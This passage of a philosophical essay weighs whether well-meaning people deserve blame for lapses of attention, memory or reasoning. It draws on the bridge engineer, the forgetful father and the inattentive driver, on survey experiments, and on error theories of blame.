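This account concedes something to the quality-of-will view, because it keeps a fault of will as a condition of blame and denies only that the will consists of desires, values and cares. But Ann's inattention is irrational in a way that makes it strange to resent. It is irrational because she values driving safely. A driver who didn't care about safety could let his mind wander without going against anything he valued. Clarke can say that the second driver is to blame because of his indifference instead.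 Even so, Ann's lapse is a fault of will only because she has good values, and the passenger's family are presumably angry that she didn't look, not that she failed to live up to her own values.

### Unreasonable belief as a clearer ground than forgetting

Ayars (2021), in *Blaming for Unreasonableness*, agrees that well-meaning people can be blameworthy but thinks that forgetful parents and inattentive drivers are the wrong examples. Her example is Marie, an engineer who has to decide whether to close a bridge while she tests it with weights. Closing a bridge is expensive and inconvenient, but she always does so when she thinks a test is too risky, and she usually judges the risk correctly. This time the bridge is old, the load is large and the evidence of danger is extremely clear. Marie has the training to draw the right conclusion, but she decides that the test is safe and leaves the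 bridge open. It collapses and kills a pedestrian.

Ayars rules out a lack of concern. Marie is not looking for an excuse to avoid the trouble of closing the bridge. Perhaps it is a sunny day, and disasters don't come to mind easily on sunny days. People often judge how likely something is by how readily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic, so Marie underestimates the danger. The weather makes the problem slightly harder, but she is still able to solve it. Her not asking a colleague to check her judgment doesn't show a lack of concern either, because the procedures leave the decision to the engineer and she has no reason to think them inadequate. She might even have checked it again herself and made the same mistake.

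Ayars thinks that Marie deserves resentment, though much less than someone who caused the collapse on purpose. The resentment rests on the thought that Marie could have known better and, given her evidence, rationally should have. The same thought distinguishes two people who each poison a friend's coffee by mistake. One used a canister labelled as sugar, while the other used one labelled as cyanide and innocently took the label for a joke. Neither meant any harm, but only the first had good grounds for believing the contents were harmless.

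From such cases Ayars develops a theory that she calls Rational Capacitarianism. It has two parts:

- A person is blameworthy for a wrong act if and only if her doing it expressed an unreasonable attitude that is attributable to her.
- An attitude is attributable to her if and only if, while she formed and held it, she had the capacity to assess the reasons for and against it and to adjust it accordingly.

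The relevant attitudes are beliefs, desires and intentions. An attitude is unreasonable if a person holds it for bad reasons or if it isn't sensitive enough to the reasons she has. Her act expresses an attitude if that attitude is one of the beliefs or desires that produce the act. Marie left the bridge open because she believed the test was safe. She is blameworthy because that belief was unreasonable and she was capable of correcting it.

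Ayars means her theory to cover malice too. She imagines one man who kills someone because he wants the victim dead, and another who kills someone while playing with a gun he irrationally believes is safe to play with. The first has a desire, and the second a belief, that he has conclusive reason not to have. Both are therefore to blame for the same kind of thing, so Ayars doesn't have to treat ill will and bad thinking as unrelated grounds for blame.

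This depends on the claim that a desire can be unreasonable in itself, which followers of Hume deny. If they are right, a man who coherently wants other people to suffer has no unreasonable desire, and the theory no longer explains why he is to blame. Arpaly's account doesn't have this problem, since on her view wanting someone to suffer is enough for blame. The theory also has difficulty explaining why Marie deserves so much less resentment than a murderer. Her evidence was extremely clear, so her belief may have been as unreasonable as the murderer's desire. The obvious explanation is that he wished someone dead and she didn't, but that makes blame depend on concern again. Ayars herself thinks severe punishment is probably appropriate only for people who showed improper concern.

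### Why only rational capacities count

Ayars limits blame to failures of rational capacities because people are not always to blame when they fail to use an ability they have. In one example, Sarah is a cheerleader whose job is to catch her teammate Jane after a flip. She is strong enough and has done it many times, but this time her muscles give way, and the fall causes a serious injury. Sarah could have caught Jane and should have, yet she doesn't seem morally to blame.

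According to Ayars, beliefs and intentions differ from muscles because a person can bring them into line with her own view of the reasons. Someone who sees that the evidence points to danger will normally come to believe it, and in doing so she makes the belief her own. Deciding to remember something is more like setting an alarm clock and hoping that it goes off. If a man forgets an errand because he never appreciated its importance, his forgetting may be a failure of rationality. If he appreciated its importance, resolved to do it, and then forgot, Ayars thinks he is more like the victim of a faulty mechanism that he was entitled to rely on. She admits that this is a difficult question and claims only that forgetting is a less clear case than Marie's.

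The distinction probably excuses the father who left his baby in the car. It is harder to apply to Bob. His belief that the boy could safely take the dog was unreasonable given everything he knew, but he held it only because he failed to remember something. Clarke says he is unsure what such a narrow view would imply about Bob or Ann.

Ruth is in much the same position as Ann. She presumably assumed that Joan was all right, and she didn't take in the evidence against this, which was across the table. If a belief is unreasonable only when it conflicts with evidence the person has taken in, Ruth's belief was reasonable and she is not to blame. If evidence in plain view also counts, her belief was unreasonable and she may be to blame. Ayars deliberately leaves inattention aside, so her theory gives strong grounds for blaming Marie but doesn't settle whether someone who simply fails to notice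 is to blame.

### Performing well and meaning well

If people praise and blame one another for how well they do things, and not only for what they want, that would help explain why Ruth's good intentions don't seem to settle whether she is to blame. In *Two Dimensions of Responsibility*, Madigan (2023) tries to show that they do by comparing people who have the same motives but perform differently. Suppose two actors care equally about a play and try equally hard, but one is superb and the other stumbles over his lines. The audience admires the first and is annoyed with the second. Since the actors' motives are the same, something else must explain the difference in the audience's reactions.

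It might be the result, which can depend on luck, as when a gust of wind carries a footballer's kick wide and costs his team the game. So Madigan keeps the result fixed as well. He imagines an inept kicker who sends the ball well off target, only for a hawk to catch it and drop it between the posts. The team wins, as it would have with a good kicker, and the fans can be delighted, but it would be odd to praise him for the kick. We seem to praise people for how skilfully they turn what they want into action, a skill Madigan calls "competence of will". He suggests that people care about this skill because they depend on one another in shared activities, which succeed only if enough participants do their part well.

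Blame works similarly. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, killing seven astronauts, an engineer might have blamed himself for miscalculating how certain seals would behave in the cold. Madigan changes the story so that the shuttle carries only robots on a purely scientific mission. The engineer could still blame himself, even though there were no moral interests at stake for him to disregard.

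These comparisons show that some praise and blame depends on competence. They don't show that resentment does, and Madigan does not claim that a well-meaning person can deserve resentment. He finds it plausible that guilt, indignation and resentment are appropriate only when something is wrong with the moral quality of a person's will, and he claims that these reactions require competence too. One of his examples is Professor Chaos, a character in the television series *South Park*, who tries to devastate a town by swapping the knives and forks in its restaurants. He means harm, but he is so bad at causing it that people laugh at him instead of resenting him.

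So in the moral cases incompetence removes blame that would otherwise be fitting, whereas Clarke needs a competent person's failure to make blame fitting where there was no ill will. We can apply Madigan's method to the lunch with Joan. Suppose that Rachel is as fond of Joan as Ruth is and as absorbed in a spreadsheet, but hears the flat remark and asks a kind question. Joan will be grateful to Rachel and let down by Ruth, though they care about her equally. Performance clearly matters to Joan, but a defender of the quality-of-will view can accept that she is disappointed in Ruth and still deny that she has grounds to resent her. The comparison doesn't show whether she has those grounds.

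### How much attention people may demand

In *Vigilance and Control*, Murray and Vargas explain what ability a person like Ruth fails to use and why others may expect her to use it. In their example, Randy promises his friend Al that he will buy bourbon on the way to the office, but he is thinking about a paper he is writing and walks past the shop. To stop, he would have had to interrupt an automatic routine. People can do this because the brain monitors conflicts between routines and plans, and can link a plan to a cue, such as the sight of the shop, that brings it to mind at the right moment. These processes help to make possible what Murray and Vargas call vigilance, the capacity to become consciously aware of considerations that matter to what one is doing. Randy has this capacity, but he exercises it less well than Al can reasonably demand.

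They contrast him with Faye, who badly needs money and walks past a shop where she would have won a large cash prize as its millionth customer. She could easily have walked in, but she had no way of knowing about the prize, so no amount of vigilance would have helped.

On this account, a demand for vigilance is reasonable partly because of the relationship between the people involved and partly because of the abilities that a person relies on and wants others to rely on. Randy told Al that he would get the bourbon, and presumably wants to be a friend who can be trusted with such things. He could protest if he were hopeless at errands and had tried to avoid being given this one, or if something had prevented him from using his abilities.

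The account helps specify how much attention a demand for regard includes, which Strawson left open. Joan can expect more attention from a friend at the same table than from a stranger across the room, but less than a patient can expect from a nurse. Ruth probably fell short even of this moderate standard. But Murray and Vargas present their account as descriptive and leave other theories to explain why moral blame is an appropriate response to someone who falls short. Their account supports the claim that Ruth should have noticed, but many defenders of the quality-of-will view could accept that claim without thinking that she deserves resentment.

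### Glitches, luck and credit

People who doubt that Ann and the father are to blame often say that their lapses were glitches. On this view, their attention or memory failed, as everyone's occasionally does, and it was bad luck that this happened when a life depended on it. Frankfurt (2008), in *Inadvertence and Moral Responsibility*, argues that people bear no moral responsibility for what they do inadvertently or for its results, and he takes this to be what common sense holds. Clarke claims that everyday judgment supports the opposite conclusion.

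Clarke makes two replies to the objection about glitches. The first is that it applies equally to narrower views such as Ayars's, since Marie did not choose to misjudge the risk either, and one could equally say that her judgment had a glitch. This is a fair point, because Ayars tries to show that Marie doesn't lack concern by suggesting that a bias may have distorted her estimate without her knowing. The more of her error the bias explains, the more Marie resembles someone whose memory failed.

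Clarke's other reply is that people accept credit when the same faculties succeed. If Ann spots a sign half hidden by a hedge, she doesn't say that her visual system deserves the praise. Credit can be due even when success involves some luck, so he finds it unclear why people should be able to refuse blame when their luck is bad.

The reply answers one version of the objection, on which the lapse isn't really Ann's own, because if her successes at noticing things belong to her, so do her failures. But the credit she gets for seeing a sign is credit for being a good driver. Nobody thinks she is a morally better person for seeing it, or feels grateful to her in the way they would if she had risked her life for them. If blame for failure matches credit for success, then Ann deserves criticism for being a careless driver. That criticism is close to Björnsson's skill blame, which is less than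 Clarke needs.

The reply also threatens the limit Clarke places on his own view. A waiter who carries a full tray through a crowd gets credit for his steady hands. If accepting credit for success meant accepting moral blame for failure, a careful person who drops a vase would also be to blame, which Clarke denies. He can answer that dropping a vase involves no fault of will. But then the claim about faults of will is his justification for blaming Ann, and the comparison with credit adds little.

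### Whether anyone could have expected better

Fernando Rudy-Hiller, who used to defend a capacity view, raises a different worry. Ayars cites his earlier argument that blaming someone for ignorance is appropriate when she had the abilities she needed to avoid it and a fair opportunity to use them. He later came to think these conditions aren't enough, because blame is fair only if it was reasonable to expect the person to avoid the wrong.

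While driving, the father was thinking about his lecture, and nothing in the car reminded him of the baby, so he was in no position to decide to remember her. Even an excellent record of remembering other things wouldn't show that remembering her was equally easy on the first morning of a new routine. Rudy-Hiller thinks people are normally entitled to rely on their memory and attention without taking special precautions. They lose that entitlement when they know they are at risk of a lapse in that kind of situation and know how to prevent one, usually because something similar has happened before. He concludes that people are typically not blameworthy for such lapses in the sense at issue here, though they may be responsible in other ways, for example by owing compensation.

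His conditions don't excuse everyone equally. Drivers know that they miss things when they think about work, especially on unfamiliar roads, and they know what to do about it. If Ann only has to know this, and doesn't have to be thinking of it at the time, she may be blameworthy even by his standard. The father had no such warning, and neither did Ruth, unless she had let friends down at lunch before.

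Some philosophers who believe that blame requires awareness think that Rudy-Hiller gives up too soon. In their view, it was obvious to the father that he had to pay enough attention to get his daughter to the centre, and how to do so. He wasn't thinking about this, but he would have said "of course" if asked. And people can reasonably expect one another to act on what is obvious to them even when it isn't on their minds. A driver should check her mirrors before changing lanes, whether or not she is thinking about the rule. These philosophers also require that the facts that make a person's conduct wrong be stored in her memory. The father knew that his daughter was in the car, Bob knew about the dog, and Carol knew that her hot plate was on, so all three can be directly to blame.

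Ann, however, never knew there was a stop sign, and Ruth had no such stored knowledge either. On this view, they could be to blame only indirectly, for letting their attention drift when it was obvious that they shouldn't. That is plausible for Ann, since driving obviously requires continuous attention, but much less plausible for Ruth, because people let their minds wander over lunch all the time and rarely have reason to think it matters.

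The standard of "enough" attention, meaning whatever amount would ordinarily get the job done, raises another difficulty. The father knew that he had to pay enough attention, but he had no sign that he was paying too little. Unlike a driver about to change lanes, who has a definite occasion for checking her mirrors, he had no definite occasion to think of the baby. Although his attention was obviously insufficient in hindsight, what he knew at the time would not have helped him correct it.

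The same philosophers object that capacity views make too many people blameworthy. They imagine a security guard watching two men whose quarrel looks likely to turn violent. He misses a burglar breaking into a building at the edge of his vision. He would usually have seen this, and it is his job to see it, yet it seems unfair to blame him. A good reply for the capacity view is that the guard, unlike Ruth with the spreadsheet, was using his attention as he should, so he didn't fall below any standard.

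Much of this disagreement arises because expecting something of a person can mean either asking them to do it or holding them to a standard. Asking the father to remember at a moment when nothing could prompt him seems unreasonable. But parents also hold a babysitter to the standard of not forgetting the baby, and they can do so without supposing that she could decide to remember at every moment. Clarke's view needs only expectations of this second kind, and it is hard to see how people could share roads or look after one another's children without them. So Rudy-Hiller's objection doesn't show that Ann and the father met the standards that applied to them, but it makes resenting them harder to justify, because a person who cared enough and had no cue to try harder has given others little to resent except the harm and the missed standard.

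### Verdicts on four cases

The table compares four views about people with ordinary abilities. The bystander fails to notice that a stranger has collapsed, because strangers don't matter to him. The person with the vase is paying attention and trying to keep it safe. "Stated" means the philosopher gives this verdict on the case, "inferred" means it follows from what he or she says elsewhere, and "unclear" means the view doesn't settle the matter.

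The entry for Ayars on the bystander assumes that failing to care about someone can count as an unreasonable attitude, and her entry on the vase is based on what she says about Sarah. Sher can probably blame Marie, because his constitutive traits include how accurately a person draws inferences. Ayars doubts that he can, because a bias hardly seems to be part of who Marie is. Sher's condition doesn't cover the vase case, because it applies to people who voluntarily do something wrong or foolish, and dropping a vase by accident isn't voluntary.

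| Case | Arpaly | Sher | Clarke | Ayars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent bystander | Blameworthy (inferred) | Blameworthy (inferred) | Blameworthy (inferred) | Blameworthy (inferred) |
| Ann, who misses the stop sign | Not blameworthy (inferred) | Blameworthy (inferred) | Blameworthy (stated) | Unclear |
| Marie, who misjudges the risk | Not blameworthy (inferred) | Blameworthy (inferred) | Blameworthy (stated) | Blameworthy (stated) |
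| Careful person who drops a vase | Not blameworthy (inferred) | Unclear | Not blameworthy (stated) | Not blameworthy (inferred) |

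## Is it a mistake to blame people for mere lapses?

Clarke thinks that Ann is to blame for the death of the passenger in the other car even though she cares about other people as much as she should, and that everyday judgment supports him. If he is right about everyday judgment, defenders of the quality-of-will view have to explain why so many people blame someone who, on their view, is not blameworthy. They could argue that people who blame Ann are making a mistake and explain why they make it, which philosophers call an error theory. Or they could accept that people are right to react to Ann as they do, but deny that this reaction is ordinary moral blame, which includes resentment and guilt.

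Philosophers report different reactions to such cases. *Responsibility for Forgetting* (Murray, Murray and colleagues, 2019) quotes a case from Chandra Sripada. Mrs Smith is playing cards when someone mentions the date, but this doesn't remind her that it is her grandson's birthday. She doesn't ring him, and he is sad. Sripada finds it intuitive that she is not morally responsible for forgetting. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless, however, write in *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions* that, according to common sense, many people are responsible for such failures, including people who leave dogs in hot cars. John Doris has suggested that cases of forgetting are too rare to matter much to a theory of responsibility.

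### Reading disrespect into harm

Matthew Talbert tentatively proposes an error theory in *Omission and Attribution Error* (2017), which Clarke quotes at length. People need to know how others regard them, so they may have become very quick to recognise disrespect, and may often see it where there is none. Cases like Ann's could easily trigger this reaction. Someone suffers harm, harm often results from disregard, and it is unclear how this harm came about. So people suppose that whoever caused it thought too little of the victim, at least without evidence to the contrary.

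It would make sense for people to err toward blame. A woman who mistakes a friend's lapse for contempt may spoil an evening and have to apologise, but if she excuses real contempt as a lapse, she may go on trusting someone who will hurt her again.

Talbert proposes that people who blame Ann apply the right standard for blame but are mistaken about her. We can test this. If he is right, people who blame her should think that she cared too little, and most of their blame should disappear once they accept that she cared enough.

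There is some evidence that people infer faults from the harm someone causes. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) describes work by Kneer and Machery, who found that observers infer more negligence or carelessness when the harm is severe. This partly supports Talbert. But a careless person may be inattentive without being indifferent, and everyone agrees that Ann was inattentive. Kneer and Machery also found that people favoured harsher penalties for severe harm even after allowing for how negligent they thought the person had been. So part of the effect of severity doesn't depend on thinking worse of the person.

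Guilt is harder for Talbert to explain. Clarke cites Nelkin and Rickless's observation that parents who forget a child in a car, with fatal results, typically blame themselves severely. This is presumably not because they misjudge their own attitudes. The father who drove to campus knows he loves his daughter. Talbert could answer that grief makes people doubt even this, and some parents may well wonder whether they would have forgotten something that mattered more to them. But it is hard to believe that every parent who feels guilty has such doubts.

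### Blaming someone who is known to care

Murray and colleagues ran three experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. In the first two, a man called Randy promises his wife that he will stop on his way home to buy ingredients for a friend's birthday cake. Just before he sets off, he gets a phone call. He thinks about the call as he drives, goes straight past the shop and gets home after it has closed.

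The researchers varied how much Randy cared about the errand and how much stress he was under. In the second experiment, he either thinks that baking a cake is very important or thinks that the party will be good enough without one. The caller tells him either that he is losing his job or that he probably won't get a promotion that would have paid for a holiday. Each participant read one of the four combinations and rated from 1 to 7 how much Randy was at fault, how much his wife should blame him, how guilty he should feel and how morally responsible he was. In the first experiment, participants instead rated how much they agreed that he was at fault, that it was fair to blame him and that he should feel guilty.

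In the third experiment, Randy forgets to submit a form that he needs for a work trip. Depending on the version, he is either keen to go, because he hopes to meet investors, or not very interested. The call is either about his father, who is in hospital with severe chest pain, or about a spare football ticket.

The table gives the effects on ratings of blame and guilt, measured by partial eta squared. This is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. By a common convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large.

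| Experiment | Participants | Blame: care | Blame: stress | Guilt: care | Guilt: stress |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Cake | 281 | 0.033 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 0.013 (not significant) |
| 2. Cake, revised | 399 | 0.034 | 0.152 | 0.017 | 0.113 |
| 3. Travel form | 387 | 0.003 (not significant) | 0.360 | 0.029 | 0.296 |

People blamed Randy a little more when he cared less, as the quality-of-will view implies. Across the three experiments, care had a small but statistically significant effect on nine of the eleven ratings. Murray and colleagues say in the abstract of the published paper that Randy's level of care does not affect judgments of responsibility, but they acknowledge that their data don't confirm that it has no effect.

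What matters most for Talbert is whether participants realised that Randy cared, and in the second experiment they clearly did. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated his care at about 5.8 when the story described him as caring and at about 2 when it didn't. Yet they still gave him some of the blame when he cared. Clarke says that ratings were generally well above the midpoint even then. Murray and colleagues claim only that average ratings of fault, blame and guilt were above the midpoint in the first experiment, and that participants thought Randy at least somewhat responsible in the other two. Even on this weaker claim, some of the blame doesn't seem to come from misreading his attitude. Participants also rated such mistakes as fairly common, particularly in the cake story, which is a problem for Doris's suggestion.

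But Randy's concerns in these stories are not quite moral ones. In the third experiment, he wants to meet investors who might put money into his company. A thoroughly selfish man could want that, so it is unsurprising that this desire didn't reduce blame. The cake is a better example, since it is for a friend's party. But a participant could believe that Randy cares a great deal about cakes and still suspect that he takes promises to his wife too lightly. A better test of Talbert's proposal would vary how much Randy cares about his wife and friend, and ask participants how much they think he cares about them.

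The stories also involve little harm, whereas Talbert is trying to explain reactions to cases in which a child or a pedestrian dies. And he expects people to imagine bad attitudes mainly when they have no evidence to the contrary. Participants in the high-care conditions had such evidence, but readers of Ann's story may have none. Talbert may therefore be right about why some readers blame Ann. To test this, researchers could give one group the original story and another group a version that makes Ann's concern clear, then compare how much each group blames her.

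Murray and colleagues think that the effect of stress supports capacity views, because stress makes it harder to use one's abilities. But defenders of the quality-of-will view can also explain this effect. If a man forgets a form because his father is in hospital, we can infer very little from his forgetting about how much he cares. We also can't conclude from the table that stress generally matters more than care. A father's chest pain and a spare football ticket are very different distractions, so a large effect is unsurprising. A bigger contrast in care might have had a bigger effect.

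### Forgetfulness as a flaw and as an excuse

People may read something other than disrespect into a lapse. In *The Catch-22 Of Forgetfulness*, Irving, Murray and colleagues investigated whether people blame someone more for a lapse if he is generally forgetful. In their first two studies, with 495 participants in all, a man lets his mind wander and burns a friend's birthday cake, or misses his bus stop and leaves a friend waiting at lunch. The researchers varied whether he was generally forgetful or conscientious, and whether, on that day, he could easily have brought his mind back to what he was doing.

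Participants blamed him more when he could easily have done so. In the cake story, average blame was about 5.1 out of 7 when he could have and about 3.7 when he couldn't have. Whether he was generally forgetful made no significant difference in either story.

Irving and colleagues suspected that forgetfulness had two opposite effects on blame that cancelled out. In the next two studies (447 participants, according to the abstract), they didn't say how much control the man had that day and asked participants to judge it themselves. In the cake study, participants thought that a forgetful man would find it harder to bring his mind back, and this lowered their blame by an estimated 0.45 points. Apart from this, his forgetfulness raised their blame by an estimated 0.63 points. The overall difference was not statistically significant. The bus story gave the same pattern.

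The last study, with 149 participants, looked at why forgetfulness might increase blame. Everyone first read that the man had burned the cake and had little control over his thoughts that day. They then learned whether he was forgetful or conscientious, and could revise their judgments. If he was forgetful, participants thought the lapse revealed more about what he was like "deep down inside", which was associated with an estimated 0.30 points more blame. They also thought he had less control, which was associated with an estimated 0.23 points less blame.

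These results support part of Talbert's proposal, since people seem to treat a lapse as revealing something about the person. But they may see only a tendency to forget things. As Irving and colleagues put it, "Genuine moral concern is no bulwark against forgetfulness." They did not ask participants how much the man cared about his friend, though. Some participants may have thought that a forgetful man who cared about her would have set a timer. If that is why they blamed him more, they were criticising him for a lack of concern, and weren't necessarily mistaken.

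The last study also can't show for certain what caused what. The researchers randomly chose which participants learned that the man was forgetful, but they couldn't assign anyone an opinion of what he was like deep down. People already inclined to blame him may have been readier to say the lapse was typical of him.

*Forgetting and blame* (Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments with 6,181 participants. Participants ordinarily judged people more blameworthy when those people attributed a failure to forgetting than when they didn't, although people who say "I forgot" usually hope for leniency. Participants tended to think that such people could and should have prevented the failure, and this judgment statistically explained the extra blame. The extra blame also affected what participants thought about compensation. But forgetting reduced blame when a person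 had tried to remember or had a cognitive impairment that made remembering harder.

The extra blame seems to depend on whether people think the lapse was preventable, which would count against Talbert, but it could also depend on whether they see disrespect in it. Effort is evidence of concern as well as of how hard something was to prevent. A woman who sets two alarms to remind her of a friend's operation has shown that the operation matters to her. "I forgot" can sound like an admission that the thing wasn't important enough to remember, which is how Ophelia took Amina's silence. An experiment could separate these explanations by describing someone who sets the alarms only because she will have to pay a fine if she forgets.

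People may also be wrong about what was preventable. *Mnemonic agency?*, a blog post on control over memory, raises the possibility that we are mistaken in thinking we control our memories. We may be able to do little more than pay attention to what we want to remember and rehearse it. If so, people who blame others for forgetting overestimate what those others could have done. This is also an error theory, but the error is about ability rather than concern, so it would threaten Clarke's view as well as everyday judgment.

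Isserow argues in *Situational Dependence and Blame's Arrow* that people are rather bad at detecting circumstances that at least partly excuse others, such as an approaching deadline or trouble at home. This may well explain why people blame their acquaintances too harshly, but it doesn't explain why they blame Ann, since Clarke says nothing in her circumstances excuses her.

### Blame as a way of finding defectors

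In *Methodological conservatism and the epistemic condition* (2017), Neil Levy argues against philosophers who want to preserve as many everyday judgments about responsibility as possible. He thinks people often judge others responsible when, by their own implicit standards, they should not. This error theory doesn't require anyone to misread Ann's attitude.

The argument, as Clarke explains it, starts from the fact that human beings have to cooperate to survive. Yet each individual often does better by defecting, which means leaving the work to others. Suppose that four households share a dam that needs mending. A day's work by one household gives each of the four a benefit of 3, but takes effort worth 5 from the household that does it. If all four work, each ends up 7 better off, since it gains 12 and uses up 5. But whatever the others do, a household does better by staying at home, because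 it saves 5 and loses only 3. If every household reasons like this, the dam doesn't get mended. If the others impose a penalty of more than 2 on any household that stays at home, working becomes the better choice.

Levy suggests that blame evolved to identify people who should be punished in this way. If so, people should blame those who defect intentionally, because they are likely to do it again. A neighbour who meant to come but forgot what day it was hasn't shown that he will cheat in future. Levy concludes that we are implicitly committed to a theory on which people are directly blameworthy only for actions that they believe will cause harm or that they want to cause harm.

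However, we can't observe other people's beliefs and desires directly, and cheats try to hide theirs. So we rely on what people do and what happens as a result, which can mislead us. A driver who kills someone by accident may provoke the same reaction as one who kills on purpose. Levy thinks the reaction can persist even when we accept that she meant no harm, much as two lines of equal length can still look unequal after we have measured them. His view is therefore consistent with the finding that participants blamed Randy while recognising that he cared.

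But defenders of the quality-of-will view can't simply adopt Levy's theory, because the theory he attributes to us would excuse Colin as well as Ruth. Colin neither believed that Joan would suffer nor wanted her to. A different evolutionary story could also explain why we blame people for lapses. A neighbour who keeps forgetting the day for mending the dam leaves it in as bad a state as a lazy neighbour does, and blaming him might make him write the date down. If forgetting were always a good excuse, lazy neighbours would claim to have forgotten. Blaming people who forget may therefore have been useful to our ancestors, in which case the reaction isn't a misfire.

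Clarke makes two main objections to Levy. The first is that identifying defectors, punishing them and blaming them are separate. The households could stop working with someone who defects, to protect themselves from further loss, without trying to punish him. We also blame the dead, whom we can't punish. And almost anyone may blame a wrongdoer, whereas only people in special positions may punish one. So it is doubtful that blame and punishment come from a single adaptation with a single purpose.

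Clarke's second objection is that the evolutionary purpose of a disposition has no moral authority. Hands presumably didn't evolve for handstands, but handstands aren't morally wrong. Even if blame evolved to deter defectors, it doesn't follow that we should blame only defectors. Clarke points out that Levy seems to agree, since Levy thinks nobody ever deserves blame and so rejects the theory that he finds implicit in our reactions.

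This objection doesn't fully answer Levy, who claims that people who blame Ann are mistaken by their own standards, whether or not those standards are correct. But then he has to show that people actually hold those standards. If they go on blaming a well-meaning man after learning all the facts, they may be breaking a rule they implicitly accept, but a simpler explanation is that they don't accept it. The evolutionary story doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it is at best a reason to expect people to have such a rule.

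### What surveys can and can't settle

We can't learn from a survey whether Ann deserves blame, that is, whether resentment and guilt would be fitting. Participants' ratings show what people think about this, but people can agree and still be wrong. For example, Kupfer et al. report that people blame someone more for a reckless act when it causes severe harm than when an identical act causes minor harm. Many philosophers think that two equally reckless drivers deserve equal blame even if only one of them hits somebody. These philosophers may be wrong, but we can't show that by counting the people who disagree with them.

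Surveys still matter to the argument because philosophers who base responsibility on what people care about often say that their view fits how we ordinarily think. Murray and colleagues conclude that these philosophers can no longer say so without qualification. The view could instead be presented as a proposal to change how we think, but Murray and colleagues say that there would then be little reason to accept it. That goes too far because, as Strawson's examples suggest, concern explains why the same ignorance excuses some people and not others, which is a reason to take the view seriously even if it conflicts with some everyday judgments.

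Surveys can also count against an error theory that depends on what people believe, as Talbert's does. But even if his theory were false, people might still be wrong to blame Ann, because they might be making some other mistake. Similarly, explaining where a judgment comes from doesn't show that it is false. People may have evolved to fear snakes, for example, but some snakes are dangerous.

Even if Ann is blameworthy, Clarke may be wrong that an unused ability is enough to make her so. In *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions*, Nelkin and Rickless trace blame for such omissions to an earlier opportunity to avoid them. They reject both scepticism about this kind of blame and the view that it depends on a person's values. On their account, the person must have been generally aware that she might fail in this way, but need not have made any choice about it. Ann could therefore be to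 blame if she knew that she tended to miss signs when she thought about work, and had a chance to do something about it.

### Hidden motives and glitches

Rosen defends the quality-of-will view in *The Problem of Pure Negligence* (2021) by distinguishing kinds of negligence. According to the chapter's summary, a negligent act expresses an insufficiently good will if the person has such a will and that will plays some causal role in what she does. Rosen thinks almost any causal role is enough. He focuses mainly on people who act from unconscious motives, such as an implicit bias, and holds that their conduct manifests ill will. If we still doubt that they are culpable, he thinks this must be because blameworthiness has some further condition.

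This lets defenders of the quality-of-will view account for some everyday judgments without calling them mistaken. When people blame someone who seems well-meaning, they may have correctly sensed a motive she doesn't know she has. But Rosen's standard seems too generous in the version of Colin's story where his sister's angry phone call about his indifference leaves him too upset to notice anything at lunch. His indifference helped cause that failure, yet the failure doesn't seem to manifest it. Unless this is one of the exceptions covered by "almost", Rosen's standard counts too much as ill will.

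The remaining cases are what Rosen calls pure or unmotivated negligence, in which no hidden motive explains the failure. Clarke reports that Rosen rejects blame in many cases of negligence because the person's failure to think of the risk was merely a glitch. If so, blaming the father would be a mistake because it treats a breakdown in his memory as something he did.

Clarke replies that calling a failure a glitch already suggests that it isn't the person's fault, which is the point in dispute. This is fair, because "glitch" can mean either that no bad motive explains the failure, which everyone accepts about the father, or that the failure is no more his than a stalled engine would be. Rosen needs a reason to move from the first claim to the second, and it can't simply be that blame requires bad motives, since Clarke denies that.

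### Responses other than ordinary moral blame

The second strategy is to accept that people are right to hold Ann's failure against her in some way. Björnsson's "skill blame" is one example. He treats remembering as a skill, which Carol exercised badly when she forgot her hot plate. Her roommates can criticise her for that and decide not to rely on her memory again, but he thinks they should not feel indignant unless she forgot because she cared too little about them.

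Björnsson can accept Clarke's point that killing someone is different from making a mistake in a quiz, since people are much more upset by a death. A pharmacist who misplaces a decimal point will feel far worse if a patient dies than if a colleague catches the error, though the mistake is the same. The seriousness of the harm explains why the reaction is so strong, but doesn't show that the reaction is moral blame.

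A better objection concerns forgiveness. Nobody needs to forgive a chess player for missing a win, even if the mistake loses her a championship. But Clarke says the father should ask for forgiveness, and quotes Gary Watson, who opposes criminal punishment in such cases but thinks "there is something to forgive". If he and Watson are right, the father's failure isn't merely a lack of skill. Björnsson could reply that people sometimes ask for forgiveness out of kindness or grief when they have nothing to be forgiven for. They do, but that seems unlikely to explain what a mother would be doing if she forgave her child's father for forgetting the child.

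Tannenbaum stays closer to ordinary moral thinking. On her view, the father's lapse was a "mere moral failure", because he didn't fulfil his obligation to take his daughter to the centre but didn't violate it. She thinks it would be inappropriate for him to feel only the regret that a blameless truck driver feels after hitting a child, since the driver fulfilled his obligations. But guilt would also be inappropriate, because the father did nothing wrong.

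Clarke's main objection is that she assumes what she needs to prove. She infers that the father's conduct wasn't wrong from the fact that it didn't come from an earlier blameworthy fault in him. But Clarke thinks conduct can be wrong without coming from an earlier fault. He agrees that people should react differently to the father than to someone malicious, but he thinks they can still blame the father, because blame doesn't always involve anger or the belief that someone meant harm.

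Failing to fulfil an obligation is hard to distinguish from violating it in a case like Randy's. He promised to get the ingredients and didn't, and his wife would naturally say he broke his promise, however much he cared about the cake. Tannenbaum can say that Randy owes her an apology and perhaps a trip to another shop. But if he owes her these because he failed to do what she was entitled to expect, he seems to have wronged her, at least slightly.

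Elinor Mason's proposal fits Ruth's case best. Mason thinks that someone who does wrong inadvertently, usually in a close relationship, may not be blameworthy in the ordinary way but can take responsibility for what she did. If Ruth rings Joan the next day and says that she should have noticed and that it was her fault, then on Mason's view taking responsibility makes her blameworthy in a new way, which Mason calls "extended blameworthiness". Mason thinks that people in Ruth's position should take responsibility but have no duty to, and that Ruth could avoid this kind of blame by refusing.

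Clarke doubts that any kind of moral blameworthiness works like this. If Ann refused to take responsibility for the passenger's death, she would still not escape blame, and his family would probably be angrier with her. Mason could reply that the family would be angry about the refusal. This reply is more plausible for Ruth than for Ann, because Joan might have nothing to hold against Ruth until Ruth shrugged off what happened.

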